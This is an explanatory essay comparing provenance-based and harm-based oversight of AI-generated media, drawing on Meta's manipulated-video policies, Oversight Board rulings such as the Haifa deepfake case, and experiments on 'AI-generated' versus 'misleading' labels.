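# Should AI oversight track provenance or consequences?

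## Two things an overseer can check: who made it and what it does

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write text, make images and video, and take actions on computers. The people who oversee the results include platform moderators, regulators, judges, journal editors and the safety staff of AI companies. An overseer can check an item's provenance, meaning where it came from, and in particular whether an AI system or a person produced it. Or they can check its consequences, meaning whether it does harm or is likely to. Lawmakers and companies have based rules on each, and sometimes on both. The choice affects which items overseers stop and which blameless people receive a label, a refusal or a fine.

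Two well-known cases show that who made an item can be a poor guide to what it does. In the first, from March 2023, a Chicago construction worker who gave his name as Pablo Xavier used the image generator Midjourney to make four pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat, because he thought it would be funny. Millions of Twitter users saw the pictures and many believed the coat was real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. The pictures did almost no harm, although Xavier came across posts that cited them as evidence of wasteful spending by the Church.

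The other item involved no AI. A Karachi advertising agency made a short film for Roshni Helpline, a charity that works against child abduction. In it, two men on a motorbike snatch a boy off the street, then bring him back and hold up a sign warning parents how quickly this can happen. According to ThePrint, a version edited to show only the snatching spread through India on WhatsApp in 2018, with claims that child traffickers were at large. Mob attacks followed. South China Morning Post's *How WhatsApp is trying to solve its fake news problem in India* reports at least two dozen deaths.

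An overseer who flags whatever AI made will stop the image of the Pope's coat and let the kidnapping clip through. One who flags whatever is likely to get people hurt will do the opposite, but that job is harder because the clip's frames don't show that it is dangerous. To recognise the danger, a reviewer has to know about the clip's missing ending and the rumours spreading where people share it.

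### The rules and the tools

A provenance rule, such as a duty to label every AI-made image, applies when an AI made or did something, whether or not any harm follows. A consequence rule, such as the law of fraud, applies when something causes harm or is likely to, whatever its origin. A mixed rule requires both an AI origin and a harm, or sets a separate duty for each. A ban on AI-made videos that deceive voters would be mixed.

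Overseers have four main ways to establish that an AI made something:

- A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator puts into its output as it produces it, and that a detector with the key can find.
- Signed provenance metadata is a cryptographically signed note, attached to a file, that records how someone made it. The main standard is C2PA, which users see under the name Content Credentials.
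- An AI detector, in the narrow sense, is software that guesses from style or artefacts whether an AI made something, without a watermark key.
- Self-disclosure means that the person who posts or submits an item declares the use of AI.

Consequence rules rely on other means:

- A harm classifier is software that scores how likely an item is to be harmful.
- In human review, a moderator or editor judges the item against a written policy.
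- A complaint comes from someone whom the item has hurt or alarmed.
- A court hears the parties and decides whether anyone broke the law.

Engineers use "provenance" more broadly than most rule-makers do. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, counts the whole history of changes to a file as provenance, and notes that the same techniques can record that a photograph came from a camera. If the Karachi film had carried a signed history of its edits, and that history had survived every forward on WhatsApp, a viewer could have found out that someone had cut it. A rule that covers only AI-made content does not use that information.

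"Made by AI" is not a sharp category either. In *AI Governance Roundtable #4*, a record of a discussion among industry, government and academic representatives in Singapore, Koh and Chen ask whether a video call with a built-in face filter counts, and what to do about a generated image that a person then reworks by hand. They also mention ordinary photographs that get labelled "AI-generated" after a touch-up in Photoshop. Such a label is a false positive, which means an overseer flags an item that should have been left alone.

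(Some measures use neither property. Koh and Chen cite WhatsApp's blocking of two million Indian accounts, 95% of which had gone over the limit on forwarding messages. A limit like that works without anyone knowing who made a message or what is in it.)

### Ten thousand items

Which kind of rule does better depends partly on arithmetic, as a made-up example can show. Suppose AI made 2,000 of 10,000 items, and that 5% of the AI items and 2% of the rest are harmful. Then 100 AI items and 160 others are harmful, 260 in all.

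Even a perfect provenance rule, one that flags all 2,000 AI items and nothing else, would catch only 100 of the 260 harmful items and would flag 1,900 harmless ones. A mediocre harm classifier would do better on both counts. If it found 70% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, it would catch 182 harmful items with about 195 false positives.

Change the population and the order flips. Let 60% of the AI items be harmful and only 0.5% of the rest. There are now 1,240 harmful items, 1,200 of them from AI. The provenance rule catches all 1,200, and the same classifier catches 868. A mixed rule, under which the overseer acts only on AI items that the classifier also flags, catches the fewest in both populations and makes the fewest mistakes. (This assumes the classifier works equally well on AI items and on everything else.)

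| Rule | First population: caught, of 260 | First population: harmless items flagged | Second population: caught, of 1,240 | Second population: harmless items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect provenance rule | 100 | 1,900 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Harm classifier | 182 | 195 | 868 | 175 |
| Mixed rule needing both | 70 | 38 | 840 | 16 |

The two populations differ in the share of all harm that AI accounts for, s, which is 38% in the first and 97% in the second. A provenance rule can catch at most that share, and only if it detects origin perfectly. If it finds only a fraction d of the harmful AI items, it catches about d × s of all the harm. A classifier with hit rate r catches a fraction r of all the harm, so the provenance rule catches more when d × s is greater than r. Against a 70% classifier, a provenance rule with perfect detection breaks even when AI accounts for 70% of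 the harm. In the second population, the provenance rule catches less than that classifier if it finds fewer than about 72% of the harmful AI items.

The word "harmful" matters in the definition of d because a watermark detector might find 95% of all AI images and still miss many of the harmful ones. People who mean harm have the most reason to strip the watermark or use a generator that doesn't apply one. The classifier has a similar problem, since people reword things to get past it.

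False positives depend instead on how often AI items are harmful. If 5% are, 95 of every 100 items flagged by a perfect provenance rule are harmless. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a flag does. People may not mind much if it adds a small label, but deleting the item or failing the student would do serious harm. A classifier produces mostly false positives when harm is rare. With only 10 harmful items among the 10,000, the same software would find 7 of them and wrongly flag about 200 others, all of which somebody would have to read.

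### What the real numbers look like

Nobody has measured these quantities across the whole internet, but fact-checkers' records give a rough idea for one kind of harm, false news. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, counts the articles that fact-checking organisations in its network publish each month. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) reports that 235 of the 1,525 articles from September 2026 (15%) concerned content created or manipulated with AI. In December 2025 the figure was 252 of 1,605 (16%), a record at the time, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026). The share is higher at the British charity Full Fact, where AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything it checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

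AI fakes seem to become more common during war without becoming the main problem. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* counted more than 5,000 user-written correction notes on X that mentioned AI-generated content during the 2026 conflict. This was a record but still a small percentage of the contested material on the platform. Some of the notes may have been wrong about whether content was AI-generated.

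If s is about 15%, even a perfect provenance rule would miss about 85% of Europe's false stories, and a review team that found one false story in five would catch more. The 15% is a share of articles, not of people misled, and it depends on which articles fact-checkers choose to check. It is also weak evidence about other fields. For example, s can be close to 100% when the concern is the behavior of an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, with little step-by-step direction.

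The best evidence on the other quantity, how often AI items are harmful, comes from Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster. It assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered falsehoods that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026 for specific harms such as scams, damage to health or street violence. The researchers judged that 46 of them (41%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to such a harm and that the other 66 had little or none. The sample is a snapshot and contains only falsehoods, so the harmful share of everything people make with AI, including birthday cards and slide decks, is surely far lower. Most AI content is therefore closer to the first population than to the second.

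### The case for checking origin

On those figures provenance rules look like a poor bargain, but their defenders have reasons that a count of catches leaves out.

One advantage of checking who made an item is that the company running the generator already knows. It can mark each output as it leaves the system, before anybody has shared it and before any harm. Members of a group at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, make this case in *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* They argue that only these companies can tell how much of an item a human contributed, because only they hold the prompts. They want the law to require a company to demonstrate a reliable detection tool before it releases a generator. Their accuracy figures are dated (about 90% for one tool for political images in the 2024 US election campaign, and up to 95% for a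 Google text watermark), but their argument that these companies are best placed to identify outputs doesn't depend on them.

Origin is also a question of fact. A platform can label an image as AI-made without judging whether it is true, fair or dangerous, and leave that to the viewer. Koh and Chen see this as a main advantage of provenance labels, since the alternative is for a government or a company to decide which claims people may trust. That power can be abused, as when officials use "false news" laws against their critics.

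Provenance also matters for accountability. Readers rely on a signed report, an exam script or a scientific paper partly because a person understood it and took responsibility for it. The Global Partnership group points out that generators let people hand in work they did not do and may not understand. In those settings, origin matters in itself. An essay that a student did not write defeats the purpose of the assignment even if it is correct, but a check on its consequences would find nothing wrong.

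Labelling depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, which weakens the case for it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it without the marking step. The Global Partnership group accepts this, so it sides with those who caution against open weights and wants limits on the spread of the most advanced generators. Those limits are a lot to accept for a labelling scheme, and people who like the labels may not want them.

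### The case for checking harm

The argument for tracking consequences is that people want to prevent harm, and origin is at best a clue to it. Koh and Chen conclude that AI-generated misinformation does damage because it is untrue, not because it came from an AI. Their roundtable met at Meta's Singapore office with a grant from Google's charitable arm, so both companies had an interest in the answer. NIST, which has no such interest, supports their point by observing that much synthetic content is not inherently harmful and that authentic content can still mislead, as the Karachi film did after someone edited it without AI.

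A consequence rule also applies to new tools without amendment. Koh and Chen describe two such laws in Singapore. The law on online falsehoods lets the government attach a correction to a false post, whether a person or a program wrote it. The harassment law covers false statements in any medium. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, applies the same reasoning to labels in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024). It argues that compulsory labels on AI content would do little about disinformation, deepfakes or intellectual property violations, and proposes voluntary labels for all content, human or AI, along with measures aimed at malicious use.

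Checking consequences is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as harm. In Singapore the government holds the power to order corrections, which will reassure some people and alarm others. Judgement is also slow. A court rules months after the event, and in India WhatsApp introduced its countermeasures after the killings. A classifier is fast, but it leaves the judgement to software, with whatever error rate that software has.

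### Technology neutrality

Lawyers debated a version of this question long before image generators existed. Under the principle of technology neutrality, a law should describe the conduct or the harm and leave the technology open. EU legislators wrote in recital 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation, that protection "should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used", citing the risk of circumvention. If privacy law covered only computers, a firm could avoid it by keeping its records in a card index, so the regulation also covers organised paper files. A rule against AI-made fakes could be evaded in the same way, by making the fakes with ordinary editing software.

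But neutrality has never been absolute. Kamecke and Körber (2008), in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework*, quote the EU's 2002 telecoms directive, under which a neutral regulation "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular technology. The same sentence allows proportionate steps to promote specific services where justified. So neutrality is the default, and a legislator who wants a rule for AI alone should explain why the AI origin matters. Koh and Chen suggest a possible reason. They think most existing rules already describe the right harms, but generators can produce too much content too quickly for people to check by hand, which might justify rules that apply when the content is created.

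## Meta's rules on manipulated video, 2020 to 2026

Meta, the company that runs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, changed its rules on manipulated video several times between 2020 and 2026, trying provenance rules, consequence rules and mixtures of the two. Much of the detail is public because of the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review its decisions about posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. It does not have to adopt the Board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

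### The 2020 policy and the looped Biden clip

In January 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, announced that it would remove manipulated videos that were made with AI or machine learning and were likely to convince an average person that someone had said words they never said. Parody and satire were exempt. The rule considered both provenance and consequences, since it required an AI origin and a particular kind of deception.

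Fakes outside the rule were easy to find. In 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread on Facebook after someone slowed it down to make her sound drunk. It was a cheap fake, meaning misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or staging. The company confirmed in 2020 that it would not remove the video under the new policy.

Another cheap fake eventually led to the end of the policy. In October 2022 President Joe Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter, placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest where she told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone took seven seconds of the footage and looped the moment when his hand touched her, so that he seemed to be groping her. A Facebook user posted the clip in May 2023 with a lewd song and a caption calling Biden a paedophile. According to the Oversight Board's *Altered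 Video of President Biden* (2024), this copy had fewer than 30 views, although others had gone viral that January. Another user reported it as hate speech. Meta's systems closed the report without review, and on appeal a human reviewer left the post up.

In February 2024 the Board agreed that Meta had applied its own rule correctly. Nobody had used AI to make the clip, and it showed Biden doing something he had not done, where the policy covered only words. The Board also thought the looping was so obvious that viewers would see that someone had edited the footage. (A minority disagreed and would have removed it.)

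But the Oversight Board thought the rule itself made no sense, and called it "inappropriately focused on how content has been created". It argued that content altered without AI was no less misleading and, because most phones come with editing features, was more common at the time. It also said that Meta had no feasible way, at Facebook's scale, to tell AI-altered content from authentic content or from content altered by other means. Almost all the experts the Board consulted agreed that the technique should not matter.

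The Board had a separate complaint about the policy's purpose. Under the human rights standards it applies, stopping people from being misled is not by itself a good enough reason to restrict speech, least of all in politics, where each side calls the other's claims misleading. Meta would have to name a harm that follows from the deception, such as interference with people's right to vote. The Board made three recommendations:

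- Meta should widen the policy to cover audio as well as video, invented actions as well as invented words, and all methods of creating or altering content.
- It should define, in a single policy, the harms it wants to prevent beyond users being misled.
- It should stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and instead attach a label which states that the content is significantly altered and may mislead.

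The Board rejected the distinction between AI and other editing tools, but its proposed label would still report a fact about the file's history, that someone had altered it. The Board saw an advantage in relying on such facts, because moderators have less room for political bias when they consider how a video was made and not whether its message is true. Koh and Chen make much the same argument for provenance labels.

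The Oversight Board was also cautious about photographs. It warned that if Meta tried to label manipulated photographs but caught only a small portion, users might assume that unlabelled photographs were genuine.

### "Made with AI"

Meta carried out the recommendation about removal. It announced in April 2024 that it would start labelling AI content in May and stop removing videos solely under the old policy in July. A Loyola University Chicago review of earlier versions of the rules found that Meta shortened the section on manipulated media. The company also moved it from the list of misinformation it removes to a list of content that gets an informative label.

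On technique, Meta did something other than what the Board had asked for. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) summarises the Board's advice as a call to label "AI-altered media that could mislead". The Board had wanted a label on misleading media altered by any method. The label that most users came to see depended on AI involvement and had nothing to do with whether a post might mislead anyone. (Meta also created two labels for deceptive content, which it applied far less often.)

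The new label read "Made with AI". Many image generators and editing programs record in a file's metadata that AI was used. Meta's software checked each uploaded picture for this record and added the label if it found one, so it did not need to judge the picture itself. Users could also declare that they had used AI, and Meta relied on them to do so for video and audio.

Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Photoshop recorded the use of its generative tools in a file's metadata, even when someone had only removed a speck of dust, and Meta then gave the photograph the same label as a wholly generated picture. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on his photograph of a basketball game and suspected that Photoshop's cropping tool was to blame. In cases like the speck of dust, the metadata correctly recorded that an AI tool had been used, but Meta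 wrongly labeled the photograph as made by AI. The metadata standard had separate codes for images wholly generated by AI and images partly edited with generative AI, but the label did not distinguish them.

Meanwhile, fakes without the metadata got no label. Meta acknowledges in its help pages that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. Some generators never add the metadata, and anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. The system therefore disadvantaged people with nothing to hide the most, because they left their metadata in place.

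In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could tap for an explanation. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that people had edited with AI rather than generated with it. The new wording avoided a false statement by being less specific, but users could not tell from the label alone what the AI had done.

People rarely clicked on Meta's AI labels. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. People saw the labels over 380 billion times on Facebook and over a trillion times on Instagram, and clicked or otherwise acted on them about 26 million and 60 million times respectively. That is six or seven actions for every 100,000 views, which Meta describes as "notable user engagement". The company did not publish how many labels were wrong, or how many AI-made items had none, so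 outsiders cannot calculate the error rates. The figures do show that labels which depend on metadata can be applied to hundreds of millions of items with little effort.

### The fake video of Haifa

The next big test came in June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. On June 15, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings and smoke. A caption across the video began "Live now" and named the Israeli city of Haifa, where Iranian missiles were falling around that time. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The Oversight Board's March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, records more than 700,000 views. Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but no human at Meta reviewed it, and Meta did not label it.

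By then Meta had three labels for manipulated media, and each failed to reach the video for its own reason.

| Label | When it applies | Who applies it | Why the Haifa video went without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Info | The file's metadata shows AI use, or the uploader declares it | Software, but for video and audio only after the uploader declares AI use | It was a video, and the uploader declared nothing |
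| High Risk | Content that someone digitally created or altered, with a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter | Meta's in-house policy teams, after human review | Nobody sent the post to those teams before the Board took the case |
| High Risk AI | The same conditions, plus reliable signs that AI was the tool | The same teams | The same reason |

The AI Info label is based on provenance, the High Risk label on harm, and the High Risk AI label on both. The policy teams looked at the post only after the Board had selected it in November 2025, and they decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter.

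The Oversight Board ruled that the post should have carried the High Risk AI label. It noted that a page already posing as a news outlet was never going to declare its use of AI. Meta's provenance check therefore caught almost no deceptive video, because it relied on the people posting the video to disclose that they had used AI. There was other evidence that this video was fake. White birds flew unrealistically through the scene, several commenters wrote that the video was AI-generated, and the news agency AFP had already identified what seems to be the same footage on TikTok as an AI fake.

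Even the right label, High Risk, would have done little to limit the video's spread. The label does not reduce a post's distribution. Meta shows a pop-up to users who try to reshare the post, which may deter some of them. Some Board members thought this too weak for wartime and wanted Meta to reduce distribution along with applying the label.

EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, wants Meta to use such labels much more often. In its comment on a separate case, about an AI-generated video of a Hungarian politician, it argued that "particularly high risk" is too high a bar and that Meta should label anything with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. Somebody would then have to judge far more posts. In the Haifa case, six people reported a viral post, but Meta could not get a human to look at it.

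### The harm checks failed too

Meta had two checks based on harm, and neither stopped the video. Supporters of consequence rules would therefore find it hard to blame all this on Meta's reliance on metadata and self-disclosure.

Meta removes misinformation if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, and Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) cites that threshold to explain why the company left the post up. The Oversight Board agreed that the video did not meet it. The fake probably added to the distress of the people it fooled, but there was no sign that it would lead Israelis to attack anyone or change what their government did. The Board was troubled, however, by how Meta had reached its decision. Meta relied on outside experts and local partners to identify dangerous claims. Because none of them had flagged this one, the company concluded,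 without making its own assessment, that the post broke no rule. Many of those partners had told the Board that Meta was responding to them less than before, partly because it had cut its internal teams.

Some members objected to the threshold. They argued that in a war, a fake can do serious damage without causing a riot, for example by making it harder for civilians to find out what is happening or to hold a government to account. They have a point, but a wider definition of harm would be harder to apply, because moderators would have more to judge and more room for error. Still, a narrow definition can exclude most of the damage that people worry about, as it did here.

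Meta's other check was fact-checking. Outside the United States, it sends suspicious posts to independent fact-checkers and shows a post to fewer people if they rate it false. A misinformation classifier flagged the video on the day it was posted and put it in the fact-checkers' queue, but they never reviewed it because Meta flags far more posts than they can review. Meta also applies a post's rating to identical or nearly identical posts, so the video might have received a "false" rating from another copy. The Oversight Board suspects that the caption laid over the picture made this copy too different to be matched.

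The user reports did not help much either. The person who eventually appealed to the Board complained that Meta was allowing "terrorism acts" on its platform, and gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was fake. A moderator reading such a complaint would know that someone was upset, but would still have to find out what was wrong with the post.

The earlier worked example treated an item as caught once the classifier had flagged it. The Haifa video was flagged, but no action followed. A harm classifier's useful hit rate therefore also depends on the share of flagged items that someone acts on in time, which falls in a crisis, when there is more to check. Meta had activated its crisis protocol, which is supposed to free up resources, for both countries, but its automated moderation systems kept using their existing models and thresholds.

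### How the video came down

The video eventually came down for reasons unrelated to AI or harm. The Oversight Board had noticed obvious signs of deception around the post and asked Meta who was behind the page. Meta investigated and permanently disabled the accounts of three of the page's administrators. It found that one had misrepresented their identity, another account belonged to the owner of an account it had already disabled, and the third had broken the spam policy by artificially inflating engagement. Disabling these accounts also removed the page and everything on it.

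Account behaviour is a third basis for action, similar to WhatsApp's limit on forwarding messages. An investigator can see that two accounts have the same owner without deciding whether the video shows Haifa or whether AI made it. One investigation also deals with every post on the page, including those that nobody has reported. It also cuts off the income, which is often why such pages exist. This page had been eligible for Stars, a scheme through which viewers pay creators. The Board thought that properly enforcing the rules on account behaviour could have prevented the harm from the start, whereas checks on individual posts are "prone to a high failure rate".

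That may be too hopeful. Meta started looking only because the Oversight Board asked, at least five months after the post went up and long after the ceasefire. Disabling the page did not remove copies elsewhere. The Board's researchers had found several unlabeled versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after it first appeared. Account rules also don't cover people with genuine accounts who post a single damaging fake or share one in good faith. Most people who passed on the Karachi kidnapping clip were probably in that position. Removing a whole page also takes down its harmless posts.

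### Did the Board contradict itself?

In 2024 the Board told Meta to stop treating AI differently from other techniques. In 2026 it appeared to reverse that position when it asked for a separate Community Standard (Meta's name for a chapter of its rules) covering only AI-generated content.

The 2024 objection and the Oversight Board's 2026 request are mostly compatible, because Meta would use a post's origin to decide what to tell viewers and its harm to decide whether to remove it. The 2024 objection was to a removal policy that would delete an AI fake but leave up an equally misleading cheap fake. The standard the Board requested in 2026 would cover how Meta preserves provenance information, how it labels AI content and what users must disclose. The Board wanted to keep these rules separate from the misinformation rules because a lot of AI content isn't meant to deceive anyone, and putting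 everything in one chapter obscures that. It also repeated that Meta should not restrict a post just because it is misleading.

When the issue was deception, the Oversight Board applied the same standard regardless of how a video had been manipulated. *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, which the Board issued four months before the Haifa ruling, concerned protest footage to which someone had added chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. The Board left the post up but held that Meta should have labelled it High Risk, because it could deceive people on a matter of public importance. It gave the same reason for the High Risk AI label on the Haifa video. Meta applies the same test of harm for both labels, which differ only in their wording and pop-up message.

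The Board changed its position on feasibility. In 2024 it said that nobody could separate AI content from the rest at scale. In 2026 it asked Meta to invest in stronger detectors, attach invisible watermarks and signed metadata to everything its own AI tools produce, and show that information to users wherever it exists. Yet in the same decision it accepted that many generators attach no metadata and that users can easily strip it. It also cited a study in which only some of the images and videos from Meta's own AI tools carried Content Credentials and received proper labels. The Board had earlier warned that patchy labelling makes unlabelled fakes look genuine. That warning applies to the scheme it proposed in 2026, but the Board did not address it. It may have decided that so much AI content was in circulation that patchy information was better than none. That view is defensible, but it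 differs from the one the Board held in 2024.

### Meta's answer and the rule of December 2026

On May 8, 2026, Meta replied to the seven recommendations from the Haifa case. Mansour, the Board's co-chair, summarizes the reply in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Meta declined to write a separate standard for AI content. It counted three recommendations as partly implemented and said it was exploring stronger Content Credentials, detection tools and watermarks. It was still assessing whether it could apply the two High Risk labels more often and publish its penalties for failing to disclose AI use.

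The remaining recommendation was that Meta stop depending on outside partners to spot dangerous falsehoods. Meta said it already did this, partly by drawing up lists of harmful claims with experts before critical events. Mansour objects that such lists help only in crises Meta anticipates. He adds that some earlier recommendations have been under "assessment" for more than two years. So Meta acted at least partly on the provenance tools, but its harm-based labels stayed as rare as before.

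In September 2026 the Board ruled on two more deepfakes and ordered Meta to remove both. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), in one of them a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to welcome refugees even if they committed rape. The councillor reported it, but again no human at Meta reviewed the reports. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and needed no AI label. A majority of the Board found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes, reasoning that would apply equally if an actor had impersonated the councillor.

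Members disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Most would have given it the High Risk AI label. One minority thought that too restrictive and preferred the plain AI Info label. Another minority would have removed the video, partly because Meta so rarely applies AI labels.

The other deepfake showed a Muslim campaigner. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left it up because its harassment rule on "unwanted manipulated imagery" does not cover fabricated actions. The 2020 policy had a similar gap, since it covered fabricated speech but not fabricated actions.

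The two rulings came with nine recommendations in total, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026). Bell (2026) writes in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* that the Board wants Meta to prioritize reported AI content. This would be a different use of provenance, because an AI origin would move a complaint up the queue and a person would then judge the post by its harm. If the software guessed the origin wrongly, a reviewer would waste a few minutes or a complaint would wait longer, but no post would get a false label.

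Meta's latest change, announced on December 2, 2026, requires labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio and limits the reach of unlabelled content. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) explains that uploaders can regain eligibility for recommendations by declaring the use of AI or asking for a review. Meta will stop recommending accounts that repeatedly fail to label such content. The requirement is new for still images, as EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) notes, and the rule took effect immediately. Instagram had already begun to restrict unlabelled profiles that feature AI-generated people, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026).

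Meta seems to have learned from the photographers' complaints, since it exempts pictures with minimal edits. InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article, reports that the visible label now reads "AI content" and that Meta will also begin to mark photographs taken with a camera. Meta admits that its detection can miss AI content or flag content that isn't AI, so it allows appeals.

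This is closer to a pure provenance rule than anything Meta had before. The penalty depends on whether the content is AI-made, realistic and undeclared, not on whether it is harmful. An undeclared AI picture of a sunset can lose reach, but the rule does not cover the looped Biden clip. A deceptive AI video becomes eligible for recommendations again once its uploader declares it, unless it breaks another rule. The Board warned in 2024 that reducing a post's distribution seriously burdens free expression, and here Meta does so without identifying any harm.

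The rule gives uploaders a reason to be honest, which the old one barely did. Meta previously punished failures to disclose only when they were repeated and somebody had escalated the case. The page behind the Haifa video could earn money from its audience, so losing recommendations might have hurt it more than a label would. But the page had not declared that the video was AI-made, so Meta's software would first have had to detect it.

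## An experiment comparing "AI-generated" labels with "misleading" labels

A process-based label, such as "AI-generated", describes how a post was made, while a harm-based label, such as "misleading", warns that the post may deceive. Meta has used both kinds. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested both on the same kind of post with 7,579 Americans to see whether readers react to them differently.

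### How the two studies worked

Each person saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. One post implied that Donald Trump had confronted New York police officers while they arrested him, and another implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Some people saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with a label in a small banner under the image. Everyone said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then answered unrelated questions, meant to take their minds off the label, before rating how much they believed the claim.

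The first study ran in October 2023 with 3,223 people and 14 posts. It used four labels, modelled on ones that platforms already had or might adopt:

- "AI-Generated" meant that someone had generated the media using AI.
- "Artificial" meant that someone had edited or digitally altered the content.
- "Manipulated" meant that someone had altered, manipulated or fabricated the media.
- "False" meant that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the media.

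These labels differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which part of the wording had an effect. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a second study in December 2023, with 4,356 people and 29 posts, and built each label from two optional parts. The first part described the process, saying that the image was either "edited or digitally altered" or "generated using artificial intelligence". The second part warned that the image "could mislead people". Because either part could be left out, this 3 by 2 design gave six versions, including one with no label.

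### What the labels did to belief

Wittenberg and colleagues report their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers about a post spread around the average. An effect of −0.14 means that the label lowered average belief by 14% of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would be more sceptical than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 times if the label had no effect. With an effect of −0.34, this would happen about 60 times in 100.

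In the October study the "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14, "Manipulated" by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" is statistically significant, but the one between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be chance. That looks like a modest advantage for blunter wording. The December study complicates it:

| Effect on belief, in standard deviations | No warning | "Could mislead people" |
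| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the process | 0 (no label) | −0.21 |
| "Edited or digitally altered" | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| "Generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.23 | −0.34 |

(Wittenberg and colleagues report the two combined labels directly. The three figures for single labels follow from the averages and interactions they give.)

On its own, the statement that AI had generated the image lowered belief about as much as the warning that it could mislead. The combined label lowered belief the most (−0.28), though by less than the sum of the two separate effects (−0.44). The difference may be due to chance. The label that the Oversight Board proposed to Meta in 2024 is similar to the combined label.

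A German experiment also found that the two kinds of label had nearly the same effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users a series of twelve Instagram-style posts, half with AI-made or AI-altered images and half with real news photographs. "AI-generated" lowered people's confidence that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. But the text beneath "Misleading" also mentioned that AI had generated the media, so this experiment, unlike the December study in America, can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of mentioning AI.

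### Sharing, and what people learned from the labels

In October, the "AI-Generated" label had no statistically significant effect on people's stated likelihood of sharing the posts (−0.04), and its effects on likes and comments were similarly small. The other three labels all reduced sharing and liking. In December, the AI label again had no clear effect on sharing (−0.07), but most of the other effects were smaller than in October, and many were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence that harm-based labels reduce sharing more is therefore weaker than the October results alone suggest.

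Belief can fall while sharing stays the same, because people also share things that entertain them. Many presumably shared the image of the Pope's coat for that reason, and people may still find an image funny after learning it is fake.

The researchers also asked people what they had learned from their label. "AI-Generated" did better than "Misleading" at helping them understand how the content was made, by 0.65 standard deviations. Surprisingly, in the December study it also did better at helping them understand whether the content was true, by 0.21 standard deviations, though in October it had come last on that question. The AI label contains no explicit information about truth, but people probably read "AI-generated" as "this never happened", whereas "could mislead" left them to guess what was wrong with the picture.

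That reading was correct for these images. All of them were both AI-made and misleading, so anyone who became more sceptical moved closer to the truth. The main limit of the two studies is that the AI label never appeared on anything true, so they can't show whether it made people more discerning or just more distrustful.

The experiment also has smaller limits. To avoid harming participants, the researchers left out posts about active wars or serious personal accusations, which are among the fakes that platforms worry about most. Each person saw one post and no feed, and some admitted that they had missed the banner at first. One author has received research funding from Meta, and Wittenberg went to work there after the research.

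### AI labels on true content

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, varied the headlines' truth and their labels independently. Their two experiments had 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. The first, in 2023, used headlines from GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest. Participants saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. Each headline had a human-written version and a ChatGPT version, and the researchers put AI labels on some of each.

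An AI label lowered people's ratings of accuracy and their willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label lowered both about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and it also lowered them for human-written headlines that were wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

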